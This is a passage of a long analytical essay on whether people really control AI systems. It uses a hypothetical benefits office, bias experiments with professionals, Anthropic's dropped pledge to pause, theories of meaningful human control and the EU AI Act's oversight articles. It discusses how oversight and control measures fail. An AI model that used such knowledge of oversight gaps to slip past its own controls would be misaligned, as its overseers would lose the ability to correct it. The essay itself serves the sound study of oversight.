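Offices A and B both have an override rate of 0.4%, but the clerk in office A corrects every error and the clerk in office B misses 92. In office C, the override rate of 5% matches the share of wrong drafts, but the clerk picks drafts at random. This corrects 5 errors and turns 95 correct drafts into wrong decisions, so the claimants would be better off without the clerk. Something like this could happen in practice, since Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

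### Eight corrections for a hundred errors

Suppose a clerk handles 2,000 drafts in a five-day week. Specialists have established that 5% of the software's drafts are wrong, so about 100 of these contain errors. The clerk corrects 8. In a test with plenty of time and no penalties, the same clerk caught 60% of the errors. The clerk can therefore recognise most errors, so something other than ability must explain why the clerk corrected only 8 that week instead of about 60.

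A lack of will could explain the gap, but workload can also account for much of it. If a proper check takes six minutes, the clerk has time for 80 a day, a fifth of the 400 drafts. A diligent clerk who checks 80 drafts at random and approves the rest unread would catch 60% of the errors in that fifth, or on average 12 out of 100. Such a clerk would catch 8 or fewer by chance in about 14% of weeks, so the result is only weak evidence that the clerk lacks the will to check. If a proper check takes two minutes, the clerk can make 240 a day and should catch about 36 errors, so workload alone would not explain the result.

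Fading attention is also possible. To separate the explanations, the assessor can place seeded errors among the daily drafts and change the working conditions on randomly chosen days:

| Change | If time is short | If attention fades | If the report deters the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 drafts a day instead of 400 | Many more errors caught | Errors caught early in the shift, fewer later | Little change |
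| 400 drafts, in short sessions between other tasks with the same total time | Little change | More errors caught | Little change |
| 400 drafts, but no report for returning one | Little change | Little change | More errors caught |

If none of these changes makes a difference, the clerk may not care. The software's log can help confirm this. A clerk who has six minutes for each draft but approves most of them after 20 seconds is not short of time. The assessor could also let the clerk mark drafts as doubtful without consequences. If the clerk marks 55 of 100 seeded errors but returns only 8 of those drafts, the clerk is paying attention, but something stops them from acting on the errors they notice.

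A large effect, such as a rise from 8% to 60%, is easy to detect with 50 seeded errors per condition. Reliably detecting a rise from 8% to 16% takes roughly 250 per condition, which might mean running the test for months.

Somebody must remove any seeded errors that the clerk approves before the letters go out. It is fairer to tell clerks that some drafts contain seeded errors, without saying which, although this may make them more careful than usual. The assessor should also compare the share of seeded errors that clerks catch with the share they catch of the software's own errors. If clerks catch half of the seeded errors but still only 8% of the software's own, they have probably learned to recognise the seeded ones.

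If the controlling subject is the office, the clerk's behaviour is only part of the evidence, because the office decided how many drafts the clerk receives and what the clerk has to do to return one. The assessor can give the office the result, 8 corrections for 100 errors, and come back after three months. An office that has hired another clerk or stopped requiring the report probably wants to control the software. If the office had the money and authority to make such changes but made none, the missing intention is more likely the office's than the clerk's.

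### Overseers who knew that the advice could discriminate

Overseers may also intervene often but for the wrong reasons, as an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to pay back from a profitable loan. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

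The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 received advice from a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

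Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. They followed the fair and generic models equally often. According to the longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), bankers with a generic model chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, when following the advice would have brought 119.8. Bankers without any advice did about as well, averaging 109.1.

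Without AI advice, participants tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. When a fair model advised them, the bias against men disappeared. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants advised by a generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The longer report is less clear about gender. In its detailed analysis, both kinds of model reduced the bias against men, and the bias reversed into one against women among male participants. In both publications, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI advice as without it.

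The participants could easily reject discriminatory advice, and they often rejected advice, but not in a way that prevented discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the group within the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because the participants were not asked to prevent it. Their pay even gave them a reason not to, since bankers would have earned more by following the generic model than the fair one (119.8 points compared with 114.9). The results show that a warning is not enough to create the intention to control, but not how people would behave if preventing discrimination were their job and their pay depended on it.

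Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that an assessor should look at the employer as well as the overseer. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Asking overseers about their own behaviour is less useful, because how much participants said they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it.

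Other experiments have found much higher rates of agreement. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington, in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with biased advice from a simulated AI system. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* puts the rate of agreement at 90%. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow biased advice in choosing among them without picking anyone less qualified. This may partly explain why the rate was higher than the 55% in the European study, and is another reason not to infer people's intentions from how often they agree with an AI system.

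### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An organisation can put its intention in writing and later withdraw it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and PC Gamer reports that this version no longer contains that commitment.

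Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

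Firstpost describes the change as weakening one of Anthropic's cornerstone safety pledges. The obvious criticism is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a developer behind its competitors, and the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. Any developer could give the same reason for continuing. If each one pauses only when it has a clear lead, none will pause while the leading companies are close together.

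A conditional commitment can express a real intention, but only for situations in which its conditions hold. Suppose a benefits office promises to suspend its software if more than 3% of refusals are wrong, provided that the neighbouring offices suspend theirs too. If the error rate passes 3% in four months of the year but the neighbours never suspend their software, the office can run its own all year without breaking its promise. The assessor should therefore ask how likely the conditions are to hold when the danger arises, and who decides whether they do.

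The fourth condition requires a settled purpose, and the purpose behind Anthropic's pledge did not outlast competition that the company could have expected from the start. Removing the pledge does not prove that Anthropic never meant to keep it. The policy was always open to revision, and earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop commitments that other developers did not match.

Anthropic could reply that its real purpose is to reduce the risk to the world, and that pausing alone might increase it. This may be right, although it depends on an uncertain prediction about what competitors would do. But the test of intention concerns whether a company intends to stop its own system in every situation where its safeguards are inadequate, and a company can sincerely intend to reduce risk in the world without intending that.

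The new policy is better evidence that Anthropic intends to monitor its systems than that it intends to intervene. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a roadmap for safety work, risk reports and external review of those reports. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a brief relaying TIME's reporting, gives the interval between risk reports as three to six months. The assessor should record which version applies, because the changelog in a later edition of the policy lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026. An actual pause, such as OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, would be stronger evidence of an intention to intervene than either version of the policy.

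### Having control and using it

One could object that the fourth condition confuses having control with using it. Someone holding the remote control arguably controls the television even if they don't care what is on. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) lists several aspects of control over a thing: whether it follows one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how easily and precisely one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. None of these requires an intention to exercise control.

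The objection is correct about controllability. But when a benefits office tells claimants that a human controls the software, they will expect someone to correct its mistakes. A clerk who could catch 60 of 100 errors but corrects 8 does not meet that expectation.

Nyholm's account partly allows for this. He notes that control can be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which a party can keep it. A skilled driver, for example, stays in control in bad weather or when tired. By the same reasoning, a clerk's control is not very robust if it disappears whenever returning a draft would mean writing a report. An assessor who wants to avoid a dispute about the word "control" can report that the office can control the software but has shown no intention of doing so.

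### Whether people should want to control every AI system

Nyholm also asks whether control over AI is always good, and argues that its value depends on who controls whom. Many people consider self-control good in itself and control over another person bad in itself. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever become moral persons, but a robot that looks and behaves like a human can symbolise one, so wanting complete control over it can symbolise wanting complete control over a person. This creates a dilemma, because giving up control over the robot may be unsafe.

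Nyholm suggests avoiding humanoid robots unless there is a strong reason for the human form. There may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot that therapists use in experimental treatment of autistic children. If people do build humanoid robots, they could control them in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

For most other AI systems, Nyholm's argument supports control. If an organisation uses AI to pursue its own goals, the system can be regarded as an extension of the organisation, and controlling it as a form of self-control. A military unit that fails to control its dangerous AI systems would then be showing a vice as well as taking a risk. The same reasoning applies to the benefits software, since it has no human form and works towards the office's goals.

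A published reply to Nyholm argues that people want considerable control over other people and AI systems, enough for the situation, but that nobody wants complete control. Complete control would take constant effort and defeat the purpose of a machine that works on its own. The reply concedes that this does not resolve the dilemma, because considerable control over a person can also be wrong. For example, a jealous partner who decides whom the other may meet does wrong without controlling everything the other does.

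The reply's second argument is more effective. Controlling another person is often acceptable, and even a duty, within the limits of a role. The head of a research team should make sure that its members work on the project, but should not interfere with their religion. Control over a humanoid robot might be acceptable within similar limits, for example to make sure that a robot for emotional support is safe and does its job.

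One weakness of the comparison is that a researcher agrees to join the team and can leave it, while it is unclear whether a robot could do either. If robots are not persons, their consent doesn't matter, but Nyholm's concern about what the control symbolises remains. Either way, the disagreement is about whether people should intend to control such a robot, while the fourth test is used to establish whether they do. If a company lets a humanoid robot act as it likes out of respect for what it represents, the reason may be admirable, but the assessor should still record that the intention to control is absent.

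## Combining the four results

The four tests identify the controlling subject and establish what it can see, what it can change and what it intends. A claim of control must pass all four. An office that sees every fault in a system but cannot stop any of them does not control the system, and more transparency would not make up for this.

The results also have to concern the same party. Suppose a developer at the supplier knows that the benefits software mistakes one-off payments for monthly income. The clerk can stop any refusal before it goes out, and the manager wants to avoid wrongful refusals. An assessor who accepted different people for different conditions would pass the office. But the wrongful refusals still go out, because the developer never told the clerk which ones to stop and the manager does not know anything is wrong.

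Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a military version of this case. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a weapon is not under meaningful human control, even if nobody intends to misuse it.

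### Connecting the people involved

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who both understands the system and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does. This can be demanding. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law of war where it will be used, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

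A connected group can share this work if the people who can act on the information receive it and have the authority to act. If the developer warns the clerk about one-off payments, and the manager allows the clerk to stop refusals that depend on them, the clerk meets all the conditions. This should also satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because one person now has both the understanding and the responsibility.

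Sometimes no single person can know enough. An airline pilot can override the plane's collision avoidance system but relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to make sure it works. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the pilot should check beforehand, personally or through others, that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot did this but an inspector was careless, the inspector may be responsible. Designers must not make such checks unreasonably hard. By the same reasoning, the clerk does not need to understand the whole model but must be able to find out which claims it handles badly.

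The assessor can test these connections by sending a warning from the developer's desk and recording who receives it, how long it takes to arrive, and whether the recipient has the authority to act on it. If the warning goes to an email address that nobody reads, the connection fails the test.

### A chain of probabilities

When several people share the work, each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose these are the success rates for faults in the benefits software:

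| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Faults remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 0.8 | 800 |
| The report reaches someone with authority | 0.9 | 720 |
| That person decides to act | 0.9 | 648 |
| The action works in time | 0.7 | 454 |

Call the four events N, R, D and W, and read the vertical bar as "given". The probability that the office stops a fault is then:

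P(N, R, D, W) = P(N) × P(R | N) × P(D | N, R) × P(W | N, R, D)

= 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45

More than half of the faults therefore cause damage, although every step succeeds at least 70% of the time. The four rates average 0.825, but that is not the probability of any outcome the office cares about. An average lets strong steps make up for weak ones. If the action never worked, the average would still be 0.65, while the product would be 0.

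The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor. Even with perfect noticing, reporting and deciding, this office would stop only 70% of faults. An improvement of ten percentage points helps most at the weakest step. Raising the last rate from 0.7 to 0.8 brings the total to 0.52, while a perfect reporting line brings it to 0.50. The difference is small, so the office should probably choose the cheaper repair.

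The rates must be conditional, as in the table. Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer if the same faults are easy at one step and hard at another. Suppose half of the faults are gradual and half are sudden. Staff notice 60% of the gradual faults and all of the sudden ones, or 80% overall. The office can stop all of the gradual faults in time but only 40% of the sudden ones, or 70% overall. These overall rates are the same as before, but most of the faults that staff notice are sudden, so the action works in only 62.5% of the cases that reach the last step. If the two middle rates stay at 0.9, the office stops 40.5% of faults instead of 45.4%. To avoid this error, the assessor should follow the same faults through all four steps.

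A backup helps less if it shares steps with the original. If two clerks independently notice 80% of faults each, at least one of them notices 96%. But if both report to the same manager, who uses the same stop button, the share of faults stopped rises only to about 54%. A second team with its own manager and its own way of stopping payments would raise it to about 70%, if the teams fail independently.

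### When to use numbers

An assessor can estimate these probabilities when faults are frequent, similar to each other and safe to stage, and when the software and staff stay the same during the test. Even then, the estimate is imprecise. With 50 trials of each step, the 95% confidence interval for the total in the example runs from about 0.33 to almost 0.6.

Chin and colleagues accept that people can describe reliability in numbers or in words. An engineer can require that a machine be available 95% of the time, but a government that wants policies voters like has no such measure. In the benefits office, nobody can test 50 times whether the head of the office would suspend the software during an election campaign. Entering 0.9 for that decision and multiplying it by the other results would make a guess look like a measurement.

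In such cases a written judgement is better. It should name the fault, give the evidence for each step, identify the weakest step and state what finding would change the conclusion. A single measurement can still decide the result. If drills show that the action works in time in only 30% of the cases that reach that step, the office can stop at most 30% of faults, however determined its head is.

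### How much control is enough

Control is a matter of degree, but the office has to decide whether to run the software tomorrow, so it needs a threshold. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and calls overseers effective if they are effective enough for the context, but it leaves open how much is enough. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) similarly say that a system can have each of the properties they require to a greater or lesser degree, but that a system completely lacking one of them is not under meaningful human control. They say that determining how much of each is enough requires close study of the particular situation.

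For repeated faults of known cost, a rough calculation can supply a pass mark. Let n be the number of faults a year, h the harm from each fault that nobody stops, and L the largest acceptable yearly harm. If the office stops a proportion p of the faults, the expected harm is nh(1 − p), so it needs:

p ≥ 1 − L / (nh)

If there are 100 faults a year, each would do €200 of harm, and the limit on total harm is €12,000 a year, the office has to stop at least 40% of them. The office in the example stops 45% and passes. If each fault would instead do €20,000 of harm, perhaps because the claimant loses a home, the office has to stop at least 99.4% to stay within the same limit.

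This calculation treats one ruined claimant as equal to a hundred who each lose €200. Many people would find the first outcome much worse, and would want the required level to rise faster than it does under the formula. Some harms have no sensible price. The required level also depends on who is exposed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to a user's signs of distress than one in a shop.

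If the office cannot reach 99.4%, it can reduce the number of faults or the harm they cause, for example by giving the software only decisions that staff can reverse before anyone suffers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about cars. A vehicle that cannot interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful control if it drives in a separate lane, where it never meets them.

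Whatever the pass mark, the assessor should report the four results next to the total, because an office that misses most faults needs different help from one that notices them all but stops them too late.

### Tracking and tracing

Other accounts divide control differently, and comparing them with the four tests shows what the tests might overlook. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in need outside, recognise the reason to help, and still be unable to leave the house, so the process does not respond well enough to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else imposed.

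Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

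Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the difference between the animals, even though its answers were right.

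The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash, because they chose to drink beforehand. With an autonomous system, someone else, such as a designer, may have made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, so it is more than a way to find someone to blame.

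On this account, human control does not require a person to approve every action or the system to follow its user's wishes. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic law as the public authorities define it, not as the driver interprets it.

Tracing overlaps with transparency and the controlling subject, and to a lesser degree with intention. Tracking differs more from the four tests. A car that brakes for a child by itself may be responding to the right reason, even though the passenger cannot intervene. The car could then pass a test of tracking while the passenger fails the test of actual control.

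### Four properties for designers

An engineer who has to build a system that responds to moral reasons needs more specific guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore translate tracking and tracing into four properties, which they illustrate with a self-driving car and a system that scores job applicants' video interviews:

1. **Explicit moral limits.** Car makers already define the conditions in which automated driving is supposed to work, such as types of road and weather, and call them the operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it only for nails.
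2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI system need compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. If the driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody may be steering.
3. **Ability and authority.** People who are responsible for the system must be able and allowed to control it.
4. **Links between actions and decisions.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know, when making it, that they are responsible for it. In the other direction, an investigator who starts from an outcome should be able to find the human decisions that led to it.

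For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from research on human–machine systems that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The assessor can use this rule to check each person named in the record. The clerk who is responsible for 400 drafts but is allowed to return only 20 has more responsibility than authority. A hiring manager who makes the final decision but merely signs off the software's recommendations may have more authority than ability.

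The fourth property requires that people can establish afterwards who was in control, which the four conditions do not. An employee who rewrites the payment rules to favour friends and deletes the records every evening is in control, but nobody can establish this later. However, none of the properties requires anyone to want to intervene. A manager may know that they are responsible for a hiring decision and still not care about it.

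### Four aspects of setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and they name four aspects that a party needs to be in control.

The party must be able to set goals and to change them later. A rejected job applicant may apply elsewhere, or give up the search and retire early. If a benefits office discovers that its target of deciding every claim within a day causes errors, but it has no way to change the target, it has lost part of its control.

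Control also needs a working loop of repeated sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing includes measuring what the last intervention achieved. The chain of probabilities above describes only one pass through this loop. If the office changes a setting and then checks whether wrongful refusals have fallen, it can correct a failed attempt, as long as the harm is still preventable.

The third aspect is requisite variety, an idea from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. The party's system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, as does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts. A powerful heater is no use in a blizzard if its settings never let it run at full power.

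A counting argument shows why the office needs a variety of responses. Suppose that 12 kinds of fault can occur, the office has 3 possible responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different faults. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can achieve it for at most one kind of fault, so the office can handle at most 3 of the 12. This limit does not apply to a command that halts everything, because it has the same outcome for every fault. Such a command is useful against unexpected faults, but it means that nobody receives any money.

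Finally, the goals of the different parts must be sufficiently aligned, both with the goals above them and with each other. The truck drivers' goals, for example, must fit the delivery company's. If one office team earns a bonus for speed and another for accuracy, each may do its job well and still undo the other's work.

### How the accounts compare

The first column of the table lists the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The other columns show approximate matches from the accounts of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and Chin and colleagues, in that order.

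| Condition for effective oversight | Tracking and tracing | Four properties | Four aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power: an action is available that averts the risk | No close match, since tracking does not require anyone to intervene | Ability and authority | Intervention, with enough variety |
| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk and the remedy | Tracing, which requires someone who understands the system | Compatible representations | Sensing |
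| Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | Partly tracing, which requires capable people | Partly ability | Partly decision-making |
| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk | Partly tracing, which requires awareness of responsibility | Partly the link to people who know they are responsible | Goal setting and goal alignment |
| No direct match | Tracking, where the system itself responds to reasons | Moral limits, and records that lead back to decisions | Changing goals over time |

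The accounts agree most on knowledge and least on intention. They differ on intention partly because they describe different things. Sterz and colleagues describe a person doing a job, so they can ask what that person intends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a whole system of people and machines, and much of that system has no intentions.

### What the four tests may miss

A system can produce good results for bad reasons. Suppose the benefits software refuses claims from certain postcodes because few people there used to be eligible. As long as few people there are eligible, the clerk finds few errors to correct. When poorer families move in, errors increase. To find such a problem early, the assessor can submit pairs of claims that differ in a single fact. The decision should change if income crosses the legal limit, but not if only the postcode changes.

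An office that stops 29 wrong payments in 29 drills may still have no response to a flood of forged claims. Chin and colleagues warn that AI systems can increase the variety people must deal with, for example by swamping courts with fake evidence. The assessor can list everything that surprised the office in the past two years and check which of those surprises its present responses could have handled. An office that could have handled only 3 of 12 is unlikely to be ready for the next one, though the list cannot show what that will be.

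The controlling subject may also have unacceptable aims and still pass all four tests, as the employee who favours friends would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control and that the commander is guilty of an unlawful attack. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues agree that meaningful control does not prevent people from using a system unethically.

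If the definition of control required acceptable aims, two assessors who agreed on every fact might still disagree about whether anyone was in control. This is a reason to record a party's aims separately from the finding that it is in control. The tracking condition is already open to such disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may dispute whether a system meets it because they disagree about which moral reasons are relevant.

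### Is the concept too vague?

In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) complains that the best-known demands for meaningful human control often fail to specify what it would look like in practice. He argues that some of these demands are effectively bans. The campaign groups Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over each attack. A weapon that selects and engages targets on its own after launch could never meet this standard. Many existing missile defences, which often work without a human in the loop and which few people object to, could not meet it either.

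Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him, and a visiting colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. Wood, wearing a thick sweater, forgets about the colleague, and the thermostat lowers the temperature. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason for a warmer room, but Wood thinks he still controlled it and neglected a duty. He argues similarly that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where each bullet lands, and uses that control criminally.

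Much of this dispute disappears once the assessor specifies the behaviour in question. For example, the shooter controls whether the gun fires but not whom the bullet hits. Wood adds that his example would work even if he could change the thermostat only early in the morning. In that case he controlled the temperature when he chose the setting but could no longer control it when his colleague arrived. The example of the commander shows that Wood's opponents also accept that people can be in control and do wrong, so the two sides agree on more than his criticism suggests.

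Wood proposes that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch. An anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers may be acceptable at night or far from any construction site. He thinks control depends on humans setting the rules the weapon follows, even if no human is involved when it fires. He calls a system "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do for them, and "will-offloading" if they defer to it instead of deciding for themselves. Software that only gives recommendations can be will-offloading even though a human makes every final choice, as with the clerk who approves every draft unread.

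This is a good argument against equating control with human approval of each action. But Wood assumes throughout that the people involved act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch. An assessor cannot assume good faith, or that a weapon will stop learning once launched.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately use imprecise words such as "sufficient" in their definition, because a factory robot and a university admissions system call for different kinds of power and knowledge. That is reasonable for a definition meant to cover both, but a law or a safety claim has to specify what is sufficient in the case at hand. For example, "The duty manager can stop wrong payments above €1,000 within 30 seconds in at least 90% of cases" is specific enough to be proved false, whereas "A human remains in control" is too vague to test.

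Wood does not want to abandon the concept either, and values it as a minimum condition for using autonomous systems. He notes that a group of government experts on autonomous weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which he regards as a later version of the same idea. The new phrase leaves the same gap, because somebody still has to say what each context requires.

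## What the law requires

Lawmakers who want a human in control of an AI system have to specify what that person must be able to see and do. For each rule, an assessor can ask which of the four conditions it requires, who has to meet them, and what would prove they have been met. A benefits office in the EU must comply with two such laws, the AI Act and the GDPR, and one in the United Kingdom must comply with the UK's version of the GDPR. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but states have discussed what one might contain for more than ten years.

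### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits is high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system (here the supplier), and the deployer, which uses it (here the benefits office). Article 14 is the main rule on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its text as of 27 July 2026.

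Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The paragraph does not define "effectively". "Natural persons" means human beings, so a monitoring program cannot be the overseer, although it could be the controller under ISO/IEC's definition.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This is the purpose of the oversight arrangement, and the person doing the overseeing need not share it. For example, a clerk who only wants to get through a pile of cases can work within an arrangement whose official aim is to protect claimants.

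Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the supplier might add a reject button and tell the office to allow six minutes for each draft.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

| The overseer must be able to | Condition | What the paragraph leaves open |
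|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Transparency | How many faults the overseer has to notice |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | Transparency, and indirectly intention | Whether awareness changes what the overseer does |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | Transparency | Whether the overseer can tell a wrong output from a right one |
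| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Actual control | How often the employer lets the overseer do so |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Actual control | How quickly the system has to stop |

The provider has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the paragraph does not require the overseer to do any of them. A provider could therefore comply fully while the clerk approves 400 drafts a day without reading them.

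Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person follows the first, the figure stays at 10%, so an auditor should check whether the second can see the first's answer. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do particularly serious harm.

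### The duties in Articles 13 and 26

Article 13 sets out the information that the provider must give the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as its accuracy, the known risks and the oversight measures. This supports the second condition, but only by getting the information to the office, which may never pass a warning about self-employed claimants on to the clerk.

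Article 14 does not specify who the overseer is, but Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Commission's original 2021 proposal had less detail on these points than the adopted Act. The person assigned may still not be the controlling subject.

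The Act does not limit how many drafts a clerk may handle. A clerk with 72 seconds for each draft arguably lacks the necessary support, but Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The supplier could set a maximum workload in the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to take measures to follow.

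Article 26(5) comes closest to requiring an intention to control. The deployer must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Because the Act addresses intention through conduct, an office that never looks at its error rate breaches the duty to monitor, whatever its managers want.

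Providers and deployers prove compliance mostly through documents. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and describes the oversight measures in its technical documentation. The deployer can produce job descriptions and training records. Langer and colleagues point out that it remains hard to set standards for when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and when they understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector could ask for the results of a test with deliberately planted errors, but Article 14 sets no pass mark.

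### Dates, guidelines and standards

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, now have until 2 December 2027. These include systems for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as the benefits software. AI systems inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the Act's general application date at 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

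The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so a standard on human oversight could supply some of the detail missing from Article 14.

The Commission's guidance has so far concentrated on questions other than human oversight. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. FPF lists guidelines still to come, including some on risk management and quality management. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, but the wording of Article 14 has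 not changed since.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

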